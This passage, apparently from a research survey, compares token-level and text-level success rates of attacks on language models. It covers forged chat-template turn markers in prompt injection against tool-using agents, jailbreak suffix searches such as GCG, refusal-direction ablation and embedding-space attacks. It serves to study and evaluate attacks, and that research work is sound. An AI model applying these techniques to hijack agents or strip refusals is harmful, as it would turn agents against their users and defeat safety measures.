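Matched and Split have the same text and the same number of tokens, so the main remaining difference is whether the markers have their reserved IDs. Matched contains words broken in ways the tokeniser would never break them, whereas Split uses the tokeniser's standard encoding of the marker's characters. Any harm from odd segmentation therefore counts against Matched, so the design should, if anything, underestimate the gap.

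### Results on tool-using models

The main experiment uses InjecAgent, a benchmark that pairs a user's task with a simulated tool result containing an injected instruction. In the "direct harm" cases the instruction calls for a harmful action, and in the "data stealing" cases it tries to extract the user's data. The researchers sampled 400 cases of each kind and counted a success when the model's next output called the attacker's tool. ASRs are in per cent and the identity gap is in percentage points:

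| Model and attack | Plaintext | Split | Matched | Reserved | Identity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, direct harm | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, data stealing | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct harm | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, data stealing | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5, direct harm | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
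| GLM-4.5, data stealing | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS 36B, direct harm | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS 36B, data stealing | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |

Reserved and Matched never differ by more than 1.7 points, so the extra tokens barely weaken the attack. Moving them to just after a marker reduced the direct-harm gap on Llama 3.1 to 44 points, but most of the gap remained.

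The researchers ran each comparison three to five times and accepted a gap only if an exact paired test was significant in every run. This was sensible because up to 23.7% of individual outcomes changed between identical runs, even at temperature 0. Seven of the eight gaps met this standard, and the exception was data stealing on Qwen3 8B.

On Llama 3.1 and Seed-OSS, the spelled-out markers did worse than plain words. Without its ID, the marker's text did not help the attacker and may even have made the model less likely to comply. On Qwen3 8B, the spelled-out markers beat plain words by 55 points on direct harm and 48 on data stealing, so the model recognised the imitation turn mostly from its text. Capitalising one letter in each spelled-out marker lowered the attack's success by 39 points on this model.

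Qwen3 8B seems to work this out by reasoning. When the researchers turned off the reasoning it normally writes before acting, the success rate for split markers on direct harm fell from 75% to 36%, while the rate with reserved IDs rose slightly, so the identity gap grew from 8 points to 50.

InjecAgent stops at the model's next tool call, so the researchers also used AgentDojo, which runs whole tasks and checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. The gaps were smaller on AgentDojo, at 10.3 points for Qwen3 8B and 6.8 for Qwen3 32B, but the attacks also succeeded less often to begin with. Llama 3.1 was tested only on banking tasks, where the ASR was 19.1% for Matched and 6.7% for Split, so removing the IDs eliminated about two-thirds of the successes.

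Deng and colleagues had earlier found no effect on Qwen3 8B when they split the markers into single characters. The probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* reproduces this result by making the model start a tool call and measuring which tool it would name. But the same split lowered the rate of successful attacks by 54 percentage points. The probability was already above 99% in every selected case, and forcing a tool call hides the cases where the model wouldn't have made one. The 54-point drop isn't a good estimate of the effect of typing the markers as text, since a tokeniser wouldn't normally split them into single characters.

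### The vector behind the ID

To test the learned vector that the reserved ID selects, the researchers also replaced it at each marker position and left everything else unchanged. On Llama 3.1, the direct-harm attack succeeded 98.2% of the time with the original vector and 96.1% with the vector of an unrelated control token, but only 58.4% with the average of the vectors for the ordinary tokens that spell the marker.

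On Llama 3.1, the ordinary token vector closest to the marker's gave 98.4%, as good as the marker's own vector, so the marker's authority there doesn't depend on having a reserved ID. On Qwen3 8B, the nearest ordinary vector did no better than the split marker.

Models probably learn to rely on these vectors during conversational training, where the markers appear at genuine turn boundaries. The researchers compared three models with their base versions, which hadn't had this training, and measured how strongly each version favoured the attacker's tool over the user's. In all three pairs, the reserved marker helped the attacker more after the training than before it. In the base versions, it had no clear advantage over the same characters typed as text.

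### How much the visible text contributes

Yang and colleagues compared the same two forms of a marker while testing a defence. Their encoder for message content has no table of reserved strings, so it always turns a typed marker into ordinary tokens. They insert the template's own markers directly as IDs. On prompts without an attack, this method produced exactly the same tokens as the standard one.

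The experiments used five models and 296 items from three tasks: judging sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions about a passage. The injected instruction was to print a harmless code, and an attack succeeded if the code appeared in the reply. The researchers ran the tests with a system prompt that only described the task, then with one that also told the model to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions in it.

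The table shows the ASR for a forged user turn, in per cent. The last column averages the paper's results for the five models.

| What comes before the instruction | Task description only | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| No marker | 62.4 | 33.6 |
| Markers as ordinary tokens | 92.8 | 43.4 |
| Markers as reserved IDs | 99.9 | 69.9 |

Without the warning, boundary-like text raised the ASR by 30.4 points, and the reserved IDs added another 7.1. Misspelled markers were as effective as correctly spelled ones, at 93.0%, so the models were responding to the general look of a turn boundary. With the warning, the text added about 10 points and the IDs about 26.

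The small contribution from the reserved IDs in the first column is partly a ceiling effect. On Llama 3.1 8B, markers made of ordinary tokens already succeeded 99.7% of the time, so reserved IDs could add at most 0.3 percentage points. With the warning, the plain instruction succeeded about 4% of the time on that model, ordinary-token markers 50% and reserved-ID markers 98.3%. The averages also hide large differences between models. Despite the warning, GPT-OSS 20B followed the plain instruction 99% of the time, while nearly every attack failed on Gemma 4 31B. The results also depend on the instruction used. With a second instruction and no warning, the average ASR was 92.0% for ordinary tokens and 90.8% for reserved IDs.

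For forged tool results, the ASR was 33.1% with reserved IDs and 7.4% without them. Only two of the five models have a template with a tool role, and nearly all of the difference comes from one of them, Qwen 3.8 27B, where the ASR fell from 66.2% to 14.5%. Even with reserved IDs, the forgery worked less often on that model than the plain instruction, which succeeded 89.9% of the time. With the warning, the forgery became relatively more dangerous, succeeding 53.4% of the time with reserved IDs and 0.7% without them.

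Removing the reserved IDs can even help an attacker. When the markers in a forged system message became ordinary tokens, the average attack success rate rose from 46.9% to 68.0%, and the rate on Llama 3.1 rose from 25.7% to 90.9%. Yang and colleagues note that the forged text then stays inside the user's current turn. With reserved IDs, it becomes a separate system message, which some of these models were less likely to follow.

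The contribution of a reserved ID therefore varies within a single model. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 58 points for attempts to trigger a harmful action through a tool result, 0.3 points for user messages requesting a code, and 48 points when the system prompt warned against such requests. Yang and colleagues didn't match the token counts, but the earlier results suggest that this makes little difference. The tasks and the room left for improvement differ much more. A reserved ID also replaces the spelled-out marker with one vector, so its contribution can be negative, and it is slightly misleading to treat it as an addition to the text.

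### Excluding control tokens from a search

Some attack searches exclude control tokens. When the agents in *Claudini* attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, the suffix couldn't contain control tokens. Their best algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 held-out requests, compared with 48% for the best existing method, so forged reserved IDs can't explain either figure. The paper's separate tests on random target tokens allowed control tokens in the suffix. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) excludes them from a simple baseline that draws ten suffix tokens at random from the non-special vocabulary.

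The exclusion covers only the tokens on the software's list. If that list comes from the developer's "special" flags, it can miss the same tool markers that Hugging Face's option misses. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* found identity gaps of 9 to 20 points on the four models it tested when the forged text was built only from unflagged tool markers.

A suffix can also acquire a control token after the search. A search that bans token 8 could still return [3, 0, 3], which decodes to "dad". A server that recognises the marker will then encode that text as [8]. A round-trip check with the server's settings would catch the change.

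The exclusion also does not stop a search from imitating a turn boundary. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) describes optimised attacks on Llama 2 and other models that confused the model about who was speaking. Some contained text that resembled the template's markers without matching them. Others left a bracket open, and the model closed it in its reply as if it were still completing the user's text. One of the most frequent tokens in the Llama 2 attacks was an ordinary token that forms part of the model's turn marker.

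Ordinary tokens can recover most of the advantage of reserved IDs. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* tested 115 to 133 alternative spellings per model, none of which produced a reserved ID, and used a separate set of cases to choose the best one. On Llama 3.1, the best spelling replaced each marker with an ordinary token whose vector was close to the marker's. It succeeded on 92.2% of the direct-harm cases, compared with 98.0% for the best attack with reserved IDs and about 40% for the split markers. The best spelling came within 2 points of the attack with reserved IDs on GLM-4.5 and within about 12 points on Seed-OSS. An attacker can type all of these spellings, so their successes would also count in a text-level evaluation.

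Banning control tokens, however, can make an attack look weaker than it is. When the researchers tested vLLM, a common program for serving models, it converted typed markers into reserved IDs in both user messages and tool results. An attacker can use the markers on such a server, so excluding them from the search leaves out inputs that a real attacker could send.

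## Who can submit token IDs, and what a token-level result shows

An attacker who can submit token IDs doesn't need to know how a server treats typed markers, because the reserved ID goes straight to the model. Most attackers don't have this access, so what a token-level attack success rate shows about real attacks depends on which attackers have it.

### Levels of access

Access to embedding vectors, the lists of numbers that the model looks up for each token ID, allows the widest range of inputs. Whoever runs the model can skip the lookup and supply vectors directly, including ones that belong to no token. For a two-token input to the toy model, there are infinitely many possible pairs of vectors. Only 49 of those pairs correspond to ordinary token IDs, and text can produce only 43 of the 49.

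An embedding-space attack searches over these vectors directly. It doesn't need GCG's trial swaps, because a vector can change by a tiny amount, and a gradient predicts the effect of tiny changes well. The resulting vectors usually don't correspond to any text. Some early attacks used rules of thumb to convert them to text, but *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* describes these as too weak to work reliably on large models. *AdversariaLLM* includes an embedding-space attack and lets the researcher limit how far the vectors move.

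Normally, only the model's operator has this access. According to vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, the server accepts vectors from clients only if the operator turns on a setting. The guide recommends doing so only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape can crash the program. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes a similar setting for the company's packaged model server, but the setting works only when that server runs on vLLM.

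An attacker with token-ID access can send any sequence of vocabulary entries, including control tokens and unusual segmentations. People who run an open-weight model themselves have this access, as do customers of a few hosted services.

Some interfaces take one raw string, and the caller writes all of it, including the template. The tokeniser then encodes the string, so only canonical tokenisations reach the model. The caller still controls the text after the user's turn. They could add the trailing space that made Vicuna comply with every request in Lin and colleagues' experiment, or write the first words of the assistant's reply and let the model continue.

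Customers usually access hosted models through a chat interface, where they supply only the messages and the provider adds the template. Someone typing into a chat app normally writes only the user's messages. The token sequences that either can produce also depend on the server. Microsoft warns in its guide to serving models for agent training that different frameworks can turn identical requests into different tokens.

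An attacker who can only plant text in a document or tool result has the narrowest access, and often doesn't know what the user asked or what text will surround the attack. Other software may also alter the planted text. *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) describes agent software that adds a status and an exit code to the output of each command and cuts the middle out of long outputs. An attack in the part that was cut would never reach the model. Planted text is still a serious threat, because it can make an agent act against its user.

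Each of these levels generally allows fewer sequences than the one before, but there are exceptions. For example, if a server encodes raw strings as plain text, the caller can't write the template's control tokens, although a chat interface would insert them.

### Which interfaces accept token IDs

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Create completion*, the reference page for an older endpoint that continues a text, still said that a prompt could be an array of tokens. The page names gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, davinci-002 and babbage-002. OpenAI's *Deprecations* had scheduled all three to shut down on 28 September 2026, and completion versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 23 October. By November, OpenAI no longer listed any of these models among its upcoming shutdowns, so the models known to accept token IDs have probably been shut down.

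Other hosted services also accept token IDs. Fireworks AI's *POST /completions*, an undated reference page, says that customers can tokenise a prompt themselves and pass it as an array of integers.

Anyone who runs vLLM can submit token IDs. Its source code defines a completion prompt as text or a list of token IDs, and a separate request type takes only token IDs. The definition of that request type rejects empty lists and negative numbers, but doesn't require a sequence that the tokenizer could produce from text.

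Much of the recent interest in token IDs comes from developers who train agents by reinforcement learning. This training uses the probability the model gave each token it generated. If the software stores only the text and encodes it again, it may calculate probabilities for a different token sequence. In a May post, LMSYS (2026) defines "token-in-token-out" as the principle that the trainer should evaluate exactly the tokens that the model read and produced. *ProRL Agent* (2026) follows this principle by sending the prompt's token IDs directly to the program that runs the model.

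A server can preserve token IDs without letting its clients choose them. In the training system *Miles v0.1* (2026), the agent sends ordinary messages. The server reuses the IDs it stored from earlier turns, encodes only the new text, and overrides any token fields that the agent supplies. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* announces an option to return the exact token IDs of a prompt and its reply. This helps a researcher check what the model received, but it doesn't let a chat user choose the input IDs.

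### A server that re-encodes its own history

In a text-based chat interface, re-encoding can affect the model's own replies as well as the user's messages. Gupta and colleagues encountered this when they tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on a benchmark of software repairs. The model solved 42% of the tasks, whereas OpenAI had reported 62%.

The agent software sent the whole conversation to vLLM as structured text at every turn. vLLM rebuilt the prompt from that text instead of reusing the token IDs the model had generated. Gupta and colleagues say that ordinary text usually converts back to the same token IDs, which is why the server could still reuse most of its earlier computation. They noticed the problem because that reuse sometimes dropped to zero in the middle of a task.

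The model sometimes generated a control token in the wrong place, and the server then treated the token's printed form as part of a tool's name. In the next prompt, that printed form was encoded as ordinary text tokens instead of the control token's reserved ID. In one case, the model tried to read part of a file and got an error about an invalid tool name. It treated the error as its own mistake, failed on a second attempt, and switched to a search, so the original read never happened.

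Gupta and colleagues changed the server to report such turns as errors, so that the agent software could request a new reply before the faulty one entered the conversation. The success rate rose to 64.6%. This rise includes the effect of the original parsing error, so it doesn't measure the harm from re-encoding alone.

A server like this removes one way for an attacker to introduce unusual token sequences. If an attacker persuades the model to write a word in an unusual segmentation, those tokens stay in the input while the model finishes its reply, but the server will normally replace them with the canonical tokenisation at the next turn. A server that keeps the original IDs would preserve them. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which describes another training system, notes that putting stored IDs back can change the prompt for the next response. An evaluation of a multi-turn attack should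 therefore use the same kind of server as the system it is meant to represent.

### Finding an attack and delivering it

Papers often call an attack "white-box" if the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. Gradients help to find an attack, whereas token-ID access is a way to deliver one, and an attacker can have either without the other:

| | Can submit token IDs | Can send only text |
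|---|---|---|
| **Can compute gradients** | Someone running an open-weight model at home | Someone who downloads an open-weight model to attack a company's chatbot built on it |
| **Cannot compute gradients** | A customer of a hosted endpoint that accepts token IDs | A user of a closed model's chat app |

Someone attacking a company's chatbot can run GCG on a local copy of the model, but they have to submit the finished suffix as text, which the company's tokeniser then converts to token IDs. An evaluation of this attacker should therefore use a gradient search to find the suffix and measure the attack success rate with the suffix entered as text.

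*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* shows how much an attack's success can depend on how the attack is found. The attacks aimed to make the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model output an exact harmful string. Those optimised on the 13-billion-parameter version never worked when sent to the smaller model without further optimisation. The search succeeded on 38.8% of strings when it could also measure its candidates' loss on the smaller model, and on 79.1% when the gradients also came from the smaller model.

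The paper also reports a search that uses no gradients. With a more efficient way of choosing which position to change, it outperformed the original GCG by about 30%. It still needed the model's output probabilities, which OpenAI restricted in September 2023 and again in March 2024. The restrictions made attacks harder to find but did not change what a customer could submit.

### Does a token-level ASR overstate the threat?

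The case that it does can be set out in four premises:

1. People who attack deployed systems can send only text.
2. Some token sequences that succeed are ones that text can't produce.
3. Attacks that use those sequences succeed less often after re-encoding.
4. An attacker limited to text couldn't find another attack that works as well.

If all four hold, a token-level ASR is higher than anything a real attacker could achieve.

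Attackers can submit token IDs to services such as Fireworks AI's completion endpoint, or to a model they run privately. Those who use a chat app or plant text in documents can send only text. The same is true for most users of products built on a token-ID endpoint, because the company that builds the product usually encodes their messages itself.

Some successful token sequences cannot be reached through text input, as boundary merges and re-segmented requests show. How much success re-encoding removes depends on the attack. It removes the entire effect of a re-segmented request, but probably little of the effect of a suffix from a well-filtered GCG search.

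The weakest claim in this argument, often unstated, is that no text attack works equally well. A restricted search might find a different suffix that is just as effective. An attacker limited to text can also try other methods. On Gemma 2, for instance, AutoDAN's typed prompts did far better than re-segmentation. The token-level ASR can therefore be higher than the success rate of the same attack when typed, yet lower than what an attacker could achieve with other text.

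### Easier options for someone with the weights

A related objection concerns people who run the model themselves. They can submit any token IDs, but they hardly need an adversarial suffix. They can write the opening of the model's reply for it, or fine-tune the model on examples of compliance. They can also use refusal-direction ablation, which *AdversariaLLM* supports with a set of harmful and harmless prompts. The attacker compares the model's internal activations on the two kinds of prompt to find a direction associated with refusing, then removes that component:

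$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r$$

Here $h$ is an activation vector and $r$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The change applies to every prompt, so the attacker doesn't have to run a new search for each request.

The objection is convincing when someone only wants harmful text from their own copy of the model. If an afternoon of fine-tuning removed the refusals altogether, the model would be little more dangerous with a token-level ASR of 90% than with one of 10%.

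This argument is less convincing for two other kinds of attacker. One rents access to a model too large to run at home, and may be able to submit token IDs but not change the weights. Some hosts also sell fine-tuning, but they can withdraw it. OpenAI stopped new organisations from using its self-serve fine-tuning in May 2026, and will stop existing customers from starting new jobs in January 2027. The other attacker has a copy of the weights but wants to affect somebody else's system. Editing the local copy does nothing to that system, so this attacker still needs an input, usually text.

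### Is it a proper worst-case test?

The opposing argument is that a token-level evaluation tests the model itself, whatever software surrounds it. It also rests on several premises:

1. Interfaces change, so a model should be safe even on inputs that today's interface blocks.
2. The set of token sequences includes everything that text can produce, so a test over token IDs also covers text.
3. A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe, so evaluators should give the search every advantage.

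Interfaces do change, sometimes giving users more access and sometimes less. vLLM has added ways to supply vectors and read token IDs, while OpenAI has scheduled the shutdown of its completion models and limited access to probabilities. The company behind a closed model can repeat its safety tests before opening a new form of access, but the developer of an open-weight model can't, because anyone with a copy can build any interface. The premise therefore matters much more for open models.

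The point about coverage is true of the set of inputs but not of the search. For a given set of requests, let $W_{\text{text}}$ be the share for which at least one typed attack would work, and let $W_{\text{ID}}$ and $W_{\text{vec}}$ be the same for token IDs and embedding vectors. Because every text input is also a token-ID input, and every token-ID input is also a sequence of vectors,

$$W_{\text{text}} \le W_{\text{ID}} \le W_{\text{vec}}$$

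A search tries only some of the possible token sequences, so its measured ASR, $A_{\text{ID}}$, is also at most $W_{\text{ID}}$, barring mistakes by the judge. But $A_{\text{ID}}$ may be above or below $W_{\text{text}}$, so it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the ASR that typed attacks could reach. For example, if a search succeeds on 80 of 100 requests and the best possible token sequences would succeed on 95, the best typed attacks might succeed on 30 or on 90.

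The last premise is correct, and it also applies to token-level tests. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* calls current attacks on language models relatively weak compared with those on image classifiers, partly because their success depends heavily on the starting prompt. A low token-level ASR may mean only that the search started from a poor prompt. Letting the search use more tokens doesn't always help either. GCG did no better when Beyer and colleagues allowed non-ASCII tokens.

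If a test aims to find the worst case, there is also no clear reason to stop at token IDs, since embedding vectors allow more inputs and are easier to search. But with no limit on the vectors, an attack can use inputs unlike anything in the model's training data, and its success may be very weak evidence about ordinary use. For an open-weight model, token IDs are a reasonable limit because standard software accepts them. For a closed model that takes only chat messages, a token-level success is better treated as a warning about a weakness that a typed attack might also exploit.

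### Matching the claim to the result

Both arguments are partly right because they concern different claims. The overstatement argument is about how often an attack would work on a deployed system, and the worst-case argument is about whether the model has a weakness. One genuine success is enough to show a weakness, but estimating how often an attack would work requires testing it with the same access the attacker would have.

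| Result | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Success with embedding vectors | Someone who controls the model's internal input can get the output |
| Success with token IDs | Someone who can submit token IDs to this model can get the output |
| Success with a raw string | Someone who writes the whole prompt, template included, can get the output |
| Success through chat messages | A user of this service, with this template, can get the output |
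| Success from a document or tool result | An outsider who plants this text can affect this agent |
| Failure with any kind of input | This search, with this budget, found no working attack |

A token-level success can also count as a text-level success without another run of the model if the researcher shows that the corresponding text produces exactly the same full input on the target server. Otherwise, the attack has to be tested again as text.

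*Claudini*'s token-level result on Meta-SecAlign-70B shows that training the model to resist planted instructions left a serious weakness, but not how often an outsider who controls only some text could exploit it.

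## Comparing attacks fairly when their inputs differ

Researchers usually compare attacks by listing their attack success rates (ASRs) in one table. Such a table is misleading if some attacks reached the model as token IDs and others as text. It can mislead even if every attack was entered as token IDs, because ASR falls more for some attacks than for others when they are sent as text.

### One rule for every method

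*Claudini* is a useful case because it kept most other conditions the same. The researchers gave AI agents the code and results of 33 attack methods dating from 2019 to 2026, and the agents wrote new methods, tested them and built on the best ones. In the tests on Meta-SecAlign-70B, every method had a 20-token suffix and a compute budget of $10^{18}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs). The best methods from two agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, succeeded in all 50 cases, while the best existing method succeeded in 41 (82%).

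The researchers had first used the program Optuna to tune 25 existing methods, trying 100 combinations of settings for each. On a practice task of making Qwen 2.5 7B output random tokens, tuning lowered the average loss of I-GCG, a GCG variant, from 4.04 to 2.24. Without this tuning, some of the agents' apparent improvement would only have reflected poor settings in the older methods.

The comparison still wasn't perfectly even. Optuna tuned the old methods on one model, whereas the Claude agent developed its methods on three in turn. The ranking of the methods also varied between models. On Llama 2 7B, tuned GCG reached a loss of 3.05, better than the 4.49 reached by claude_v82, one of the agent's two best methods on average.

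The ranking on Meta-SecAlign-70B can stand for an attacker who has the weights and can submit any token IDs. All the attacks were submitted as token IDs, and 50 successes out of 50 is better than 41. This assumes that the older methods could also use any token sequence. If GCG had kept its usual round-trip filter while the agents' methods searched without one, GCG would have had fewer candidates to choose from.

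The 100% can't be compared directly with a text-level result, though. With deterministic decoding, the text-level ASR of the same attacks could be anywhere from the share of inputs that keep the same token IDs when converted to text and tokenized again, up to 100%.

### When the order could change

A researcher can sometimes rule out a change in order with the tokeniser alone. Suppose attack A has a higher token-level ASR than attack B, and let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the shares of their full inputs that change in the round trip. Re-encoding can lower A's ASR by at most $f_A$ and raise B's by at most $f_B$. A therefore stays ahead if

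$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{ID}}(A) - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{ID}}(B) > f_A + f_B$$

The agents' methods led by 18 points on Meta-SecAlign-70B, so they would still lead if the two shares add up to less than 18%. That is unlikely for unfiltered 20-token suffixes, but the order might not change even if the total is higher. The older method would come out ahead only if the agents' attacks lost at least ten more cases than the older method did, after counting any cases the older method gained.

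The agents had little reason to look for suffixes whose tokens stay the same when decoded to text and re-encoded. A sample configuration in their instructions sets the final input to tokens, and they were trying to lower the loss on those tokens. In the practice task, the researchers excluded target sequences that would change when re-encoded, but they did not restrict the suffixes in this way.

A round-trip filter might also slow some of the new methods more than it slows GCG. For example, claude_v63, one of the methods that reached 100%, adapts an older method called ADC. Like PGD, it adjusts weighted mixtures of vocabulary entries. It runs six of these searches in parallel, so each step produces six token sequences. GCG produces hundreds of candidates per step, each differing by one token from a suffix that may already pass the filter. If 8% of the ADC sequences passed, as for random 20-token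 sequences in the toy vocabulary, at least one of the six would pass in only about 39% of steps. The method would probably need to re-encode candidates that fail the filter instead of discarding them.

The agents' attacks might still do well as text. Each suffix comes after a plain-language instruction to print "Hacked", and some suffixes also contain readable instructions, which may still work when the tokens change. Text input might also show a difference between the top two methods, which both score 100% with token IDs.

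### An example in which two attacks swap places

In an invented example, a researcher tests two attacks on the same 100 requests. Attack A searches over all token sequences. Attack B uses a round-trip filter that checks only the suffix, so it misses a few boundary merges.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that survive the round trip | 40 | 98 |
| Successes among these | 36 | 77 |
| Inputs that change | 60 | 2 |
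| Successes among these, as token IDs | 54 | 1 |
| Successes among these, as text | 24 | 0 |
| **Token-level ASR** | **90%** | **78%** |
| **Text-level ASR** | **60%** | **77%** |

A leads B by 12 points with token IDs and trails it by 17 points with text. Both rankings are correct, because A works better for someone who runs the model on their own machine and B for someone who types into a chat window.

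A third attack, which is fluent and exists only as text, might succeed on 70% of requests. If the researcher compares it with the token-level results of the other two, 90% and 78%, it ranks last. If the researcher enters all three attacks as text, its success rate is 10 percentage points higher than A's.

The timing of the text-level test matters too. A researcher who picks the attack with the highest token-level ASR and tests only that one as text will report 60% and never learn that B reaches 77%. Similarly, a single search that keeps only its lowest-loss suffix can discard another suffix that would work better as text.

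### The same defence attacked with generated text

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) attacked Meta-SecAlign-8B, a smaller version of the model, with ordinary text. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained with reinforcement learning, wrote the injected prompts. It could send a prompt to the target and receive the reply, and its reward was 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it didn't.

Nearly every prompt fails at first against a strong defence, so the attack model has little to learn from. With a standard training method, it soon settled on a narrow set of prompts, and its average success rate was 5% per attempt. Yin and colleagues added a bonus for variety that grows when successes are rare, and gave those successes more weight in training. The success rate rose to 87% per attempt, and to 100% when at least one of ten prompts had to succeed.

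These are text-level results. The target's own tokeniser encoded each prompt before the attack model got its reward, so the training already accounted for re-encoding. There is no token-level ASR to compare them with, because the attack model's token IDs belong to Qwen's vocabulary and stand for different strings in the target's Llama vocabulary.

In *Claudini*, the best methods from Opus and Kimi reached 84% and 92% on the same 8-billion-parameter model. It's tempting to set those figures against the 87%, but the two experiments differ in much more than the form of the input:

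| | Agent-designed suffix search | Trained attack model |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the target | Token IDs | Text |
| Attacker's access | Weights and gradients | Prompts and replies only |
| What the attack can change | 20 tokens after a fixed instruction | The whole injected prompt |
| Work per case | A new search, limited to $10^{17}$ FLOPs | Writing prompts, after training once on 100 examples |
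| Attacker's goal | Make the model print "Hacked" | Varied, such as inserting a phishing link |
| Test of success | The target word | A verdict from GPT-4o mini |
| User's tasks | 50 general instructions | 13 benchmarks, including questions and long documents |
| Attempts | One suffix, one greedy reply | Ten prompts, scored singly or together |
| Competing attacks | Other token searches | Handwritten, search-based and trained text attacks |

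Entering the agents' suffixes as text would remove only the first of these differences, and the others could easily have a larger effect. The trained attack model's success rate per attempt ranged from 61% to 97% across benchmarks. Training it on 300 examples from three benchmarks, instead of 100 from one, raised the average from 87% to 99%.

A fair test would give both attacks the same requests, goal, judge and number of attempts, and send both as text to the same copy of the model. Until someone runs that test, no one can say which attack is stronger. However, Meta-SecAlign-8B is clearly vulnerable even to attackers who can send only text, not token IDs.

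The 100% result for the larger model is an even worse comparison, because the researchers gave attacks on that model ten times as much compute and ran it with its weights rounded to 4 bits, compared with 16 bits for the smaller model.

### Fourteen optimisers under one budget

In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) compared 14 search algorithms on the same task with the same compute budget. The targets were Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 26B. Each algorithm attacked each model 45 times, with three random starts for each of 15 harmful requests. Each run used a 20-token suffix and $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs, roughly the compute used by an original GCG run. They ranked the algorithms by the lowest loss in each run and averaged the ranks.

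PAL came first, with an average rank of about 3 out of 14, followed by MAC at about 3.5. Both are variants of GCG, which averaged about 4.5. Differences of less than 1.48 weren't statistically significant, so PAL's lead over GCG was significant but MAC's wasn't. HotFlip, the oldest and simplest method, came last. MAC also beat GCG on the random-token task in *Claudini*, which is some evidence that its advantage isn't specific to one setup.

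The appendix lists round-trip filtering for GCG, MAC, PAL, GASLITE and RAL, and re-encoding of candidates for QCG. The descriptions of the other eight algorithms mention neither. The sample code for writing a new algorithm encodes the starting suffix separately, searches over token IDs, computes the loss from those IDs, and decodes the best suffix only at the end. The ranking may therefore mix losses from inputs that text can produce with losses from inputs that it can't.

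This mixture probably doesn't affect which methods rank highest. PAL, MAC and GCG did well despite discarding candidates, while some lower-ranked methods, such as HotFlip and AutoPrompt, had no filter listed and so may have had more sequences to choose from. Entering all the suffixes as text would more likely increase the leaders' advantage than reverse it. The order among the unfiltered methods is less certain, because text input may weaken them by different amounts.

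Ben-Tov and Sharif also had an automatic judge assess the replies. Ranking the algorithms by judged harmfulness gave nearly the same order as ranking them by loss, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so the loss predicted success well. They don't specify whether the model received token IDs or text when it generated those replies. They released the suffixes and replies from every run, so another researcher could enter the suffixes as text and compare the new replies with the originals.

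Attacks described as "black-box" can differ in their access to the model. Ben-Tov and Sharif classify RAL as black-box because it doesn't use gradients, and they call it the strongest algorithm of that kind. It did about as well as GCG. But RAL needs to submit token IDs, and the benchmark also gave it the model's output probabilities. Yin and colleagues also describe their setting as black-box, but the attack model they trained had neither token-ID input nor output probabilities.

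### What a limit of 20 tokens allows

A fixed limit on suffix length in tokens favours attacks that choose their own token IDs. With a limit of two tokens, a search over the toy vocabulary can use [ab, cd]. Typing the same four letters produces three tokens, because "abcd" encodes to [a, bc, d], so the typed attack exceeds the limit even though its text is identical. A researcher can avoid this by counting tokens after re-encoding the full input.

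Attacks that change characters are harder to fit into a token budget. The text "abcd" encodes to [a, bc, d]. Changing the c to d gives "abdd", which encodes to [ab, d, d]. This one-character edit changes two of the three tokens, so a limit of one changed token would rule it out. Replacing the token bc in the original with ab gives "aabd", which changes two characters, so a limit of one changed character would rule out that edit.

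Fluent attacks often need many more than 20 tokens, because they surround the request with a story or a set of instructions. Ben-Tov and Sharif measured how much such text can contribute on Gemma 3 12B. The average success score was 2% when they added 20 exclamation marks to each of 100 harmful requests, and 72% when they put the same requests and exclamation marks inside a handwritten jailbreak template. Optimising the 20 tokens within the template added at most about 6 points. Under a budget that counts only the optimised tokens, the versions with and without the template would be equal, although the template accounted for nearly all of the increase in success.

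*Claudini* includes some methods designed to produce readable text, but it doesn't test them as fluent attacks. The researchers removed the parts that encourage fluency or use a judge, so that every method had the same task of making the model produce exact tokens. COLD-Attack, which originally balanced readability against success, came last among the existing methods on random tokens. The researchers warn that a low rank on this task doesn't mean a method is weak.

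### Comparing the cost of different attacks

Compute offers a more even basis for comparison, but it has biases too. Both comparisons of search algorithms use the same approximation for the cost of running a model once:

$$C = 2N(i + o)$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, excluding the table of token vectors, and $i$ and $o$ are the numbers of input and output tokens. Computing a gradient afterwards takes twice as many FLOPs as the run itself. For a model with 8 billion such parameters and 100 tokens in total, one run takes $1.6 \times 10^{12}$ FLOPs, so a budget of $10^{17}$ FLOPs allows 62,500 runs. If a fluent attack adds 200 tokens, the same budget allows only about 20,800.

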